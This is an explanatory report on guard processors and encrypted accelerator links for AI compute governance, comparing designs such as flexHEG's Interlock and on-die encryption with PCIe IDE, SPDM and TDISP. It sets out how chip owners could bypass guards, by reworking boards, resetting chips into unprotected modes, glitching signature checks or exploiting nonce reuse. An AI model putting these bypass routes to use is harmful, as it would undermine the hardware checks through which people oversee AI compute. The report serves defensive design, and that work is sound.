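# Encrypted accelerator links keyed by an external security processor

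## Guard processors, accelerator links and the bypass problem

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the heavy computation of training and running AI models. Frontier training runs use thousands of accelerators, and a few companies control their supply, so several proposals for governing AI would enforce rules through the chips. Some of these proposals add a separate security processor, or guard, that checks or controls what the accelerator does. The guard might count the operations in a training run or block work the owner is not licensed to run.

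An owner with a soldering iron and plenty of time may be able to connect the accelerator to the rest of the machine by a route that avoids the guard on the circuit board. A bypass is any way of using the accelerator productively without the guard's authorization. To prevent this, designers can seal the guard and the accelerator inside a casing that detects tampering. They can also build the accelerator to communicate only over encrypted links whose keys the guard holds or controls, so that it rejects data sent over a new wire without those keys. As of October 2026, no complete system with keyed links of this kind is publicly known, although manufacturers ship some of the parts and researchers have proposed others.

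### The accelerator and its connections

The processor die sits in a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's weights and other working data. The host link, usually PCIe (the standard expansion bus of computers), connects the accelerator to the server's CPU, which supplies programs and data. Peer links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect accelerators to each other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 as roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second to memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. A guard that must inspect or encrypt all traffic therefore has to handle about seven times as much on the peer links as on the host link.

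NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 accelerators, shows how many connections there are. Each compute tray has two boards, and each board carries two accelerators, a CPU and two network interface controllers (NICs), which send data to other racks. The NVLink connections run to switches in separate trays. A management network also connects to the baseboard management controller, a small processor that monitors the hardware.

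Many of these components run their own firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, some of which form a system processor with access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. An owner who could replace that firmware might be able to bypass the guard processor without tampering with the wiring.

### The flexHEG proposal

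The most detailed public proposal for a guard is flexHEG, originally conceived by David Dalrymple. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, described its parts: a secure processor that checks whether a computation complies with the rules, sources of information for that check, a mechanism that detects tampering and disables the chip, and a power source that keeps the protections running when the owner unplugs the machine. One information source was an "accelerator interlock", which instructions would have to pass through before the accelerator could load them.

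The memo set two conditions. Decision-makers had to be able to change the rules without new hardware, and there had to be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, short of leaving the device permanently inoperable. The second condition is severe because, the memo argues, penalties may be worthless once a violation has caused a catastrophe, so rival states need confidence that none of them is technically able to cheat.

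Three April 2025 reports commissioned by the UK research funder ARIA relaxed these requirements. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that key aspects of the original vision were probably technically and politically infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody could justifiably trust the tamper protection and the update mechanism to be essentially flawless before wide deployment. Early devices would need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of each device's owner and location, which the original vision was meant to avoid. The reports also make enforcement optional, since a guard could merely certify what an accelerator has done. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the most distinctive advantages in international governance, where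 the parties have most reason to suspect each other. On security, Petrie and Aarne ask only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. A keyed link could meet this much more attainable standard while failing the memo's.

In the technical report, the Interlock is a component on the accelerator's data path. It could be a block on the accelerator die, a small chip beside it, part of the memory or a separate relay. If all data and instructions enter through the Interlock, the guard can monitor or control the flow while treating the accelerator as a black box, which makes the design easier to adapt to unfamiliar chips. The Interlock can also encrypt whatever leaves the protected casing. The drawback is performance, since the Interlock must keep up with the traffic.

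Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC as the component outsiders could most realistically modify, because modern NICs already have programmable processors and encryption hardware. But a NIC is on only one of the accelerator's routes. In an NVL72 rack, traffic between accelerators travels through the NVLink switches, so a NIC-based Interlock could not monitor it. The guard could use the NIC to read the accelerator's memory directly, though Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify those reads. They also note that retrofitted hardware may be easier to decouple from the accelerator than hardware on the main chip.

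Progress towards a working device is hard to judge from public evidence. The 2024 memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator, so it observes the workload without being in the data path. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed flexHEG-based verification among four mechanisms that merit near-term research investment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) left open whether off-chip measures could cover every accelerator that lacks built-in security.

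### The secure enclosure

The casing is flexHEG's main defence against rewiring. It could enclose a single chip, a board, a tray or a whole rack. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, which is enough to verify past use. A guarantee about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the accelerator before an intruder can defeat the guard or extract its keys.

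One design embeds a fine conductor in a winding pattern throughout the wall of the casing and continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties. A drill that breaks the conductor changes the measurement. A battery powers the sensors when external power is off. Another design uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from the particular electrical properties of the wall, so that opening the casing corrupts the key. This needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, while the response time of active sensors is closer to milliseconds.

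One response is to erase all keys and data, which protects secrets but may leave the owner with a usable chip. To prevent that, charged capacitors could discharge into critical circuits and burn them out, which Petrie and Aarne consider a good option for retrofitting. A chipmaker could instead build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, and design the chip to stop working once they close. A more experimental suggestion is nanothermite, a reactive material that would destroy parts of the chip with intense local heat.

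These protections must accommodate hardware that runs hot and breaks often. An NVIDIA B200 dissipates up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid must cross the security boundary, or heat must pass through it. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Failed parts cannot be repaired if nobody may open the casing. Larger casings are easier to design, but they hold more parts that can fail, and one successful breach exposes every accelerator inside.

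Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can likely compromise even the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. They count four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US certification for cryptographic modules, and know of no public break of any of them, but researchers did break an older IBM module. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a chip that is destroyed by tampering as medium feasibility and one to five years away. If these assessments are right, a casing may deter many owners, but it does not satisfy the memo's original condition.

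### The owner as adversary

The adversary here is the accelerator's owner, who has the hardware, controls the host computer and its software, and wants to run work that the guard would block. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out how far this departs from chip security's usual aim of protecting users' secrets from other people.

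Confidential computing, a typical use of hardware encryption, protects a workload while it runs on somebody else's machine. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026) presents it as an answer to the data-security and privacy concerns of organizations that move sensitive workloads. A hospital that rents a cloud server, for example, might fear that the operator will read its patient records, so it switches encryption on and declines to send data if the machine fails its checks. An owner who wants to evade a guard, by contrast, supplies both the workload and the machine and would gladly leave encryption off. Petrie and Aarne note that the trusted execution environments on which confidential computing relies make false workload records harder to produce, but do not stop a developer from running other software with no guarantees built in. Current confidential-computing hardware may therefore supply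 useful encryption engines and keys, but not the means to compel their use, which a governance scheme needs.

Owners also differ in how much they mind getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt an earlier scale with three types of attacker: those who spend little and strongly fear discovery, those who spend substantially but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. Petrie and Aarne work mainly with the last two, the covert and the overt adversary.

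A company evading domestic rules would have to act in secret. It could involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk, and it could alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. (Dozens of people took part in the technical side of Volkswagen's emissions fraud, so a company might involve more than a few.) A state that secretly violates a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists to the task and may have helped design the guard, but inspections and tamper-evident seals still constrain it. They don't constrain a state that openly abandons the treaty. That state can assign thousands of experts, destroy some accelerators to learn how they work, and apply what it learns to the rest.

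The defender has some advantage when an attacker must modify many devices. Stealing a model's weights may require compromising only one device, whereas escaping a limit on computation might require compromising thousands or millions, so the cost of each modification matters. This advantage disappears if one discovery works on every device. In Petrie and Aarne's example, an enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the key to firmware the accelerator needs to run, but a single leaked copy of that firmware could unlock every device. A firmware flaw, or a secret shared by many accelerators, would be just as damaging to a scheme of keyed links.

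### Keys, signatures and trusted start-up

In symmetric cryptography, both ends of a link use the same secret key. If a guard and an accelerator share a key, the guard can encrypt a program and the accelerator can decrypt it, but anyone else who obtains the key can do both. Symmetric encryption is fast enough for bulk traffic. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one public and one private. A guard can encrypt a fresh symmetric key with the accelerator's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The private key can also produce signatures, which anyone with the public key can check.

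Hiding traffic is not enough on a link that the owner can touch, because the owner might alter it blindly. Authenticated encryption both hides data and detects changes, and AES-GCM is the usual algorithm. For each message the sender chooses a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. The AES cipher turns the key, the nonce and a block counter into a stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines this keystream with the message by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree:

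ciphertext block i = message block i ⊕ AES(key; nonce, i)

Because the keystream does not depend on the message, hardware can compute it in advance, so encryption adds very little delay. The sender also computes an authentication tag, a short check value that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. If the owner flips one bit of an encrypted command on the wire, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the command.

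A nonce must not repeat, because reusing it repeats the keystream. Suppose the keystream is 0110. The message 1010 becomes 1100, and if the sender reuses the nonce, the message 0011 becomes 0101. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 1001, which equals 1010 ⊕ 0011 because the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper knows the first message, they can then compute the second. Reusing a nonce can also expose the secret value used to compute the tags, which allows an attacker to forge messages. Owners know most of what they send to their own accelerators, so they are unusually well placed to exploit a repeated nonce.

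A certificate ties a public key to an identity. The manufacturer might sign the statement "this public key belongs to accelerator 1234", and a guard that already has the manufacturer's public key can check it. Such a chain of checks must start from a root of trust, a component on which the other checks depend. This is typically a small program in read-only memory together with a key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip.

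Secure boot uses the root of trust to check firmware before it runs. If the owner installs a version that accepts unencrypted traffic, the signature check fails and the chip does not start it. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who make an unprotected chip accept a bad signature by disturbing the supply voltage at the instant of verification. Rollback protection blocks older firmware that is genuine but flawed. For example, if version 7 has a flaw that switches off link encryption and version 8 repairs it, the chip records in secure memory that version 7 is obsolete and from then on rejects it, despite its valid signature.

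Attestation lets one device prove its state to another. A guard sends a random number, and the accelerator returns that number with a fingerprint of its firmware, both signed with its private key. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The proof depends on the private key staying secret. In discussing how to check where chips are, O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who can read out the key can load it into another chip and let that chip answer. The industry standards SPDM, IDE and TDISP apply these techniques to devices and their host links.

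Existing proposals already include parts of a keyed-link scheme. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves an accelerator and limiting who receives the keys, to cap the number of connected chips. In the Interlock design, the guard controls the key exchange between machines. Extending the idea to every accelerator link would make rewiring a board less useful, because a wire that bypasses the guard can't supply a missing key. Much of the burden would then fall on the accelerator, which must protect its own keys and reject traffic not encrypted with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds severe, unsolved hardware-security challenges in relying on AI chips for that kind of protection, so it is unclear whether keys can prevent bypasses that solder and casing cannot.

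## Where the encrypted link must end for rewiring to fail

Before an accelerator can compute on encrypted data, some component has to decrypt it. If the guard decrypts it, the wire from the guard to the accelerator carries plaintext, and an owner can attach a different device to that wire. If the accelerator decrypts the data inside its own die, the wires on the board carry only ciphertext. But this achieves little if the accelerator also accepts plaintext from any device.

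### Ways to rewire a board

Once past the enclosure, an owner could escape the guard by reworking the board, which means changing its components or connections after manufacture. Four kinds of rework matter here:

- Removing the guard and leaving the accelerator with its original host.
- Routing a link around the guard, which stays in place and continues to handle some of the traffic.
- Moving the accelerator to another board that has no guard.
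- Joining two accelerators directly, so that they exchange data on a link that no guard controls. Petrie and Aarne list a related attack in which an owner adds bridge devices to combine supposedly separate clusters.

Routing a link around the guard may be the hardest of these to detect remotely, because the guard can keep sending accurate reports about the other links. If the owner removes the guard, the reports stop, which may prompt an inspection.

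Fast links make improvised wiring difficult. The H100's PCIe link carries 128 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which is 32 gigabits per second in each direction on each of its 16 lanes. At that rate, each bit lasts about 31 picoseconds, and the signal travels roughly half a centimetre along a circuit board in that time. A badly matched wire weakens or reflects the signal, and the receiver starts to misread bits.

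There is little public evidence on how much protection this gives. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic in a mode that leaves it unencrypted. The reply confirmed that this was possible but listed some obstacles. The attacker might struggle to obtain an analyser for a proprietary protocol, would probably have to modify the board's traces, and might disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt the data. The reply gave no measurements, and it concerned eavesdropping rather than rewiring. Rewiring is easier in one respect, because an owner who joins two accelerators needs no analyser when both chips already use the protocol.

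Signal quality is also less of an obstacle to moving an accelerator to a new board than to patching a wire onto its existing one. A new board can have properly designed traces, and server manufacturers routinely make such boards. NVIDIA sells some accelerators, including a version of the H100, as plug-in cards that fit an ordinary server. A well-funded owner could pay for one good board design and copy it, so a scheme meant to stop states shouldn't rely on the difficulty of high-speed wiring.

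### Three places to end the encryption

In design A, the guard inspects plaintext. The accelerator interlock in the 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* could work this way, since the memo does not require encryption between the secure processor and the accelerator.

In design B, the usual form of the Interlock, the guard encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure but exchanges plaintext with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say the encryption point depends on the size of the enclosure: wires inside a sealed tray could carry plaintext, but an enclosure around a single chip would ideally require encrypting everything that leaves the chip. They also describe an easier version in which the guard reads a buffer on the data path and other hardware does the encryption. If the designer builds the Interlock into the accelerator die, the plaintext wire runs inside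 the chip and the design comes close to C.

In design C, the encryption ends inside the accelerator die and the guard controls the keys. The table assumes that the owner has already defeated any enclosure and that the accelerator in design C refuses every peer the guard has not authorized.

| Rework | A: guard inspects plaintext | B: guard encrypts outgoing traffic | C: encryption ends on the die |
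|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the guard | Accelerator works with a plain host | Accelerator works with a plain host but can't read a compliant cluster's traffic | No new keys arrive, so the accelerator can't start work |
| Route a link around the guard | Traffic on the new route escapes inspection | Traffic on the new route escapes inspection and encryption | The accelerator discards whatever arrives without a valid key |
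| Move the accelerator to another board | Accelerator works normally | Accelerator works there but can't join a compliant cluster | Accelerator stays idle unless an authorized guard issues keys |
| Join two accelerators directly | They exchange plaintext | They exchange plaintext | They can't communicate unless a guard issues keys for that link |

If an owner removes the guards from 1,000 accelerators under design B, those accelerators can't read a compliant cluster's traffic, because the cluster's guards encrypt their session keys only for approved endpoints and the rewired accelerators have no guard to decrypt them. Compliant devices also reject what the rewired accelerators send. The rewired accelerators can't load protected models either, because under Petrie and colleagues' proposal, guards encrypt a model's weights before the weights leave a device, possibly so that only specific other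 devices can decrypt them. But each of the 1,000 accelerators still accepts programs from an ordinary CPU and can exchange data with the others, so the owner has an unmonitored cluster large enough to train new models from scratch.

A partial bypass may be worse than a full one. If the owner leaves the guard in place and reroutes only one link, the guard still decrypts data from the compliant cluster and passes it to the accelerator, which can then send it out in plaintext over the rerouted link. Design B excludes an accelerator without a guard, but it may not exclude one that has both a guard and an extra wire.

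The same weakness appears in systems that researchers have built around unmodified accelerators. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a security controller, a separate computer with its own processor and memory, that controls access on a PCIe network. The controller exchanges encrypted data with the customer and can switch accelerators between a secure and an insecure world. The accelerators work in either world, which is convenient for a cloud operator but means they would also work for an owner who disconnected the controller.

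### A gate that accounts for other paths

In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) does consider paths around the guard, although the adversary is software. WADJET is a gate on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, that also contains an ordinary processor and an accelerator. The processor normally starts a job by writing to the accelerator's control registers, which specify where the data is and how large the matrices are. With WADJET, a separate authority encrypts each approved job, a list of 12 such writes, and gives it a sequence number. The gate decrypts the job, checks all of it, marks it as used and only then performs the writes itself.

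To prevent bypasses, El-Hadedy wired the chip's buses so that the processor can reach the gate but not the accelerator's registers. The registers have no address on the processor's side, so software can't write to them. In hardware tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones.

El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope and assumes that control of the gate's key, reset and configuration is trustworthy. A reset clears the key and the record of used jobs, and the bus layout holds only while the FPGA keeps its configuration. The accelerator also has direct connections to memory, so bulk data never passes through the gate. WADJET is good evidence that a designer can stop software from bypassing a guard, but on a server board the counterpart of that bus layout is the copper wiring, which the owner can change.

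### A working precedent for on-die encryption

The closest precedent for design C is an experimental version of Graphcore's GC200 accelerator, described in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023). This version adds encryption engines to the die, between the PCIe connection and the processor cores, and a separate microcontroller to the board to manage them. Customers check an attestation from the microcontroller and then send it their data keys, which it loads into the engines. In the chip's trusted mode, the host cannot reach the accelerator's memory or configuration registers. The additions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed the training workloads by less than 5%.

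Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype is vulnerable to physical attack at the connection between the microcontroller and the accelerator, and on the unencrypted links between accelerators. They would fix the first by moving the microcontroller's functions onto the accelerator die, and the second by adding encryption engines to those links. A designer who wants to keep the microcontroller separate would instead have to protect the keys on their way to the accelerator.

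For governance, a more serious problem is that the trusted mode is optional. The chip enters it when something writes to a configuration register, and a reset returns it to normal mode after erasing the keys and memory. The erasure protects customers because nobody can recover their data afterwards. But an owner who wants to avoid the guard could reset the chip and use it as an ordinary accelerator.

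NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also extends protection into the accelerator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of that mode, describes PCIe as an untrusted connection between two trusted domains, one around the CPU and one around the GPU. Here too, the user chooses whether to use the protection. An accelerator that has encryption engines but still accepts plaintext in another mode resists rewiring no better than design B, because a plain host or another rewired accelerator can use it in that mode.

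### The argument for design C

The argument that design C defeats rewiring depends on seven premises:

1. On every link that normally carries programs or data, encryption and authentication end inside the accelerator die.
2. No other interface, such as a debug or management port, can carry a useful workload or switch off the protection.
3. The accelerator refuses every unencrypted or unauthorized link in every state that the owner can put it in, including after a reset or a loss of power.
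4. The accelerator accepts a link session key only if its guard has issued or approved that key.
5. The accelerator can distinguish an authorized guard from a counterfeit or an emulator.
6. The owner can't extract the accelerator's keys or alter its checks at a worthwhile cost, and success with one accelerator does not unlock the rest.
7. The guard authorizes only permitted uses, and its authorization lapses if the owner later disconnects it.

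If all seven hold, the owner can still rewire the board, but the new connection is useless because the accelerator discards unauthorized messages and a device without the key can't read what the accelerator sends.

The Graphcore prototype satisfies premise 1 on the host link but not between accelerators, and it was not designed to satisfy premise 3. If premise 3 fails, most of the attacks in the table work again, however good the encryption is. Premise 7 is easier to overlook. If it fails, a guard might approve a connection for a harmless workload, and the owner could then cut the guard's wires and use the same connection for something else.

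Most of the premises describe the accelerator, so the guard can no longer treat it as a black box, which was much of the Interlock's appeal. Under design C, an assessor has to trust the accelerator's firmware, key storage and start-up process, and its manufacturer has to cooperate. In return, the owner must attack the chip instead of the board. Petrie and Aarne expect that physically tampering with logic on the chip would require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and deposit material at microscopic scale. Premise 6 covers more than physical attacks because an owner who exploited a firmware flaw would not need that equipment.

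### In-line guards and key brokers

The guard in design C can either carry the traffic or only broker keys. An in-line guard shares one key with the accelerator and another with the device at the far end. It decrypts each message, inspects it and encrypts it again. A key-broker guard issues or approves a key for the accelerator and its peer, which then communicate directly.

An in-line guard can read the programs, the data and their destinations, but it may have difficulty interpreting them because each accelerator in a large training run may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, as Petrie and Aarne point out. They would like the guard to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the main computing units) on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat some of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results.

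It also matters how much an in-line guard checks before it lets anything through. El-Hadedy tested this in a software model by combining the first writes of one approved job with the remaining writes of another. When the model authenticated each write separately, it accepted them all, and in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts the accelerator started a job that nobody had approved. Requiring consecutive sequence numbers prevented these starts but still let the first writes through. When the model held back all writes until it had verified the whole job, none got through. Valid encryption on every packet therefore doesn't guarantee that anybody approved the whole workload.

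A key-broker guard sees which devices request a connection, when they request it, and what their attestations contain. It can therefore limit the number of connected accelerators or refuse to issue new keys after a licence expires. To count operations or check training data, the guard would need reports from the accelerator or some other access to its contents. It could read the accelerator's memory directly, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocked third-party devices from doing so.

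If the owner disconnects an in-line guard, the connection breaks at once because the devices on either side do not share a key. A link set up by a key broker can keep working after the broker is disconnected, until the key expires or the accelerator requires a new one.

### How much traffic each guard must handle

Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost of encryption as a share of an H100's computing capacity, which they put at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit integer operations per second. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Authentication adds roughly half as much again, for a total of 75. For NVLink's 900 gigabytes per second, the calculation is:

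(900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3.4%

They report this as about 3%. For PCIe they report about 0.5%, which is correct: at PCIe's bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second, the result is 0.48%. But the formula printed beside that figure mistakenly uses 3,000 gigabytes per second, the bandwidth of the accelerator's memory, which would give 11%.

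These are order-of-magnitude figures, as Petrie and Aarne say, and they do not predict how much a training run would slow down. The H100 reaches its peak rate on matrix multiplication, which is a poor match for the steps of AES, and a chip designer would use dedicated circuits for the encryption. The Graphcore prototype's four engines handle 16 gigabytes per second each, or 64 in total, and all of its security additions occupy less than 1% of the chip. As a rough estimate, scaling those additions up to 900 gigabytes per second would take at most about 14% of a similar chip. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the additions would not need to grow with bandwidth and newer manufacturing processes fit more circuitry into the same area.

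The 11% figure applies to encrypting the traffic between the die and its high-bandwidth memory. Graphcore avoided this overhead because its chip has about 900 megabytes of memory on the die itself. An H100's memory is outside the die but inside the same package, where an owner can't reach the connections by reworking the board. A designer concerned only with board-level rewiring could therefore leave that traffic unencrypted.

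An in-line guard would have to do more cryptography than the accelerator, because it decrypts each message and encrypts it again. For NVLink and PCIe together, this would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 7.8% of an H100's capacity, but the guard is supposed to be a small, easily audited chip. It would also need enough connections to carry all the data in and out. The fastest NICs that Petrie and Aarne mention handle 100 gigabytes per second, far less than NVLink.

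If full encryption is too expensive, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample of the traffic. The sender attaches a tag to every block of data, but only some tags are genuine, following a schedule known to the sender and the receiver. The receiver checks some of the genuine tags. If it checked one block in 1,000 on average, an unauthorized device that sent 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding every check. Sampling could keep an unauthorized sender off a link, although a single altered command would probably get through. It would not keep the data secret, so a rewired device could still read whatever the accelerator sent.

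A key broker needs very little bandwidth. If it issued a new 32-byte key every second for each of 20 links, it would send 640 bytes per second. Even if certificates and other messages increased this a thousandfold, the total would be less than a millionth of the NVLink traffic. In the Graphcore prototype, an off-the-shelf microcontroller manages the keys for engines that run at the full speed of the PCIe link.

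A designer could combine the two approaches, with an in-line guard on the host link and a key broker for the peer links. The programs that the CPU sends would pass through the guard, and its cryptography would need about 1% of an H100's capacity instead of 7.8%. El-Hadedy summarizes a system called ccAI that inspects and encrypts all PCIe traffic in front of an unmodified accelerator, with a reported overhead of between 0.05% and 5.67%. WADJET's gate carries only the commands that start jobs, which adds about 10 microseconds per job regardless of how much data the job uses. It needs less than a fortieth as many logic blocks as ccAI, though the two systems use different types of FPGA. Such a guard needs fewer resources because it checks where the accelerator will read and write, but not what the data contains.

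## Encrypting the link between host and accelerator

Three industry standards already supply most of the cryptography that design C needs on the host link. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets a host authenticate a device and agree on keys with it. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts and authenticates PCIe packets. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) attaches part of a device to a protected virtual machine, whose memory the CPU hides from the host's operator. The standards' designers wanted to protect cloud customers from that operator, so trusted software on the CPU normally holds the keys. A guard would have to hold them instead.

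### Authenticating the accelerator

When the machine powers on, the accelerator first checks its own firmware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a root of trust on the die verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, and the hardware then blocks any changes until the next reset. Meanwhile, the CPU uses unencrypted packets to search the PCIe bus for devices. Once it finds the accelerator, the two can exchange messages through Data Object Exchange, a set of registers that acts as a mailbox.

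These messages follow DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). The requester, normally the host, asks the questions, and the responder, here the accelerator, answers them. Makaram and Harriman (2021), in *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, set out the steps for CXL, an extension of PCIe for sharing memory that uses PCIe's encryption for its ordinary input and output:

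1. The two sides compare their capabilities and agree on algorithms.
2. The accelerator returns a chain of certificates that leads from the manufacturer's root key to the accelerator's own public key.
3. The accelerator signs a random number from the requester to prove that it holds the matching private key.
4. The accelerator returns signed measurements (fingerprints) of its firmware and configuration.
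5. The two sides agree on a session key.

The last step is usually a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The requester chooses a secret number *a* and sends g^a, where g is a public value. The accelerator chooses a secret number *b* and sends g^b. Both can now compute g^ab, but an eavesdropper who sees only g^a and g^b can't feasibly do so, because the exchange uses a mathematical group in which recovering the exponents is too hard. The accelerator also signs the exchange, so nobody between the two can substitute their own numbers.

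So far, only the accelerator has proved its identity. SPDM optionally lets the accelerator require a certificate and a signature from the requester before it completes the session. Cloud customers have little need for this, since they want to check the GPU and it doesn't matter which customer the GPU serves. A guard scheme does need it, because an accelerator that doesn't authenticate the requester will open an encrypted session with any CPU the owner connects, and the encryption would then protect traffic that bypasses the guard.

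### Encrypting the packets

The SPDM session protects messages in the mailbox, but the mailbox is far too slow for programs and data. The encryption hardware in the PCIe ports needs separate keys, which the requester sends through the SPDM session using a small protocol called IDE_KM. CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, part of the documentation for an open-source root of trust, lists the fields of a key-programming message: a port, a stream, a direction, a sub-stream, a choice of key set, a 256-bit key and a 64-bit initial value for the counter.

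A stream is a protected connection between two ports. It has three sub-streams, one each for request packets that need no answer (mostly writes), request packets that need one (such as reads), and the answers, called completions. Each sub-stream has its own key and counter in each direction, so a stream needs six keys.

The port at the other end, called the root port if it belongs to the CPU, needs the same six keys. Both ports also need settings that identify which traffic belongs to the stream. Williams's *Add IDE establishment helpers*, a proposed addition to the Linux kernel, handles these settings and leaves the keys to the platform's trusted software. According to Williams, Intel's scheme for protected devices, TDX Connect, sets up the root port's registers itself, while AMD's counterpart, SEV-TIO, relies on ordinary system software to do it.

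When both ends have their keys, the requester tells them to start using the new key set. A stream's "enable" bit doesn't prove that they have done so. The PCIe specification, as Kardashevskiy quoted it in the review of the Linux code, permits software to set the bit before it has finished programming the keys, but strongly discourages doing so.

The CPU can now send its first encrypted packet, for example a write of 256 bytes to the accelerator's memory. The root port uses the key and counter for writes to encrypt the data with AES-GCM, and computes a 96-bit authentication tag over the data and the packet's header. Each side keeps its own copy of the counter, so the packet doesn't include it. If the owner records the packet and sends it again, the tag no longer matches because the accelerator's counter has increased. A random guess at a tag succeeds about once in 8 × 10²⁸ attempts.

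The header normally stays readable because switches need it to route the packet, though newer versions of PCIe include an option to encrypt part of it. Anyone watching the link can see whether a packet is a read or a write, which address it concerns and how much data it carries, but can't alter these fields without invalidating the tag. A guard could therefore measure the volume of traffic on a link without holding its keys. IDE doesn't protect the low-level messages that manage the link itself.

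In the CXL design Makaram and Harriman describe, a receiver that detects a failed check drops all protected traffic until somebody resets the link, which also erases the keys. An owner can therefore easily break a session but can't send forged commands by doing so. CXL also has a faster "skid" mode for memory traffic, in which the receiver may act on data before checking its tag. In this mode, one tag covers up to 128 units of data instead of 5. A guard scheme should avoid this mode because an unauthorized command might take effect before the receiver rejects it.

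Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, distinguishes encrypted link streams, which connect two directly attached ports, from selective streams, which pass through switches that can't decrypt them. If an attacker inserts a switch between two devices that expect a link stream, the devices fail to establish a secure connection. With a selective stream, the devices don't detect the switch this way, but it can at most copy ciphertext.

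To refresh the keys, the requester loads new ones into a spare key set while the old set carries traffic, and then switches over without losing data. CXL Consortium's *Compliance Chapter Updates for TSP ECN* (2024) includes a test of this kind, in which host software or a key-management agent reprograms the ports after starting traffic. The counter alone would hardly ever force a refresh. An H100 can receive 64 gigabytes per second over PCIe, or 250 million packets of 256 bytes. With one tag per packet, a 64-bit counter would last about 2,300 years:

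2⁶⁴ ÷ (2.5 × 10⁸ per second) ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds

A guard that wants its permission to expire therefore needs the accelerator to enforce a separate time limit.

### Locking the accelerator's settings

Encryption doesn't stop a machine's operator from changing the accelerator's settings, for example to make it fetch data from a different address. TDISP addresses this with two security managers, one in the host's trusted software and one on the device. They control a device interface, which is the part of the device that a virtual machine uses. In Makhija (2025), in *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security*, the interface has four states:

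- CONFIG_UNLOCKED is the default. The host can change the settings, and data is not secure.
- CONFIG_LOCKED follows a lock request. The settings are now fixed, so the virtual machine can check them before it trusts the device.
- RUN follows a start request, and the virtual machine can use the interface for protected work.
- ERROR signals a security breach or another fault.

According to Solomon, the lock covers the standard PCIe settings and the device's own registers for memory mapping, caching and direct memory access. The device must report tampering with these settings or registers to the virtual machine. It must also prevent its management function, which the operator controls, from weakening the protection of the interfaces that function manages.

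A guard could use the lock to ensure that nobody changes a configuration after the guard has approved it. But the host can return the interface to the unlocked state by sending a stop request. TDISP does not require the accelerator to refuse ordinary work in that state, so it does not force the owner to start a locked session.

### Giving the key holder's role to a guard

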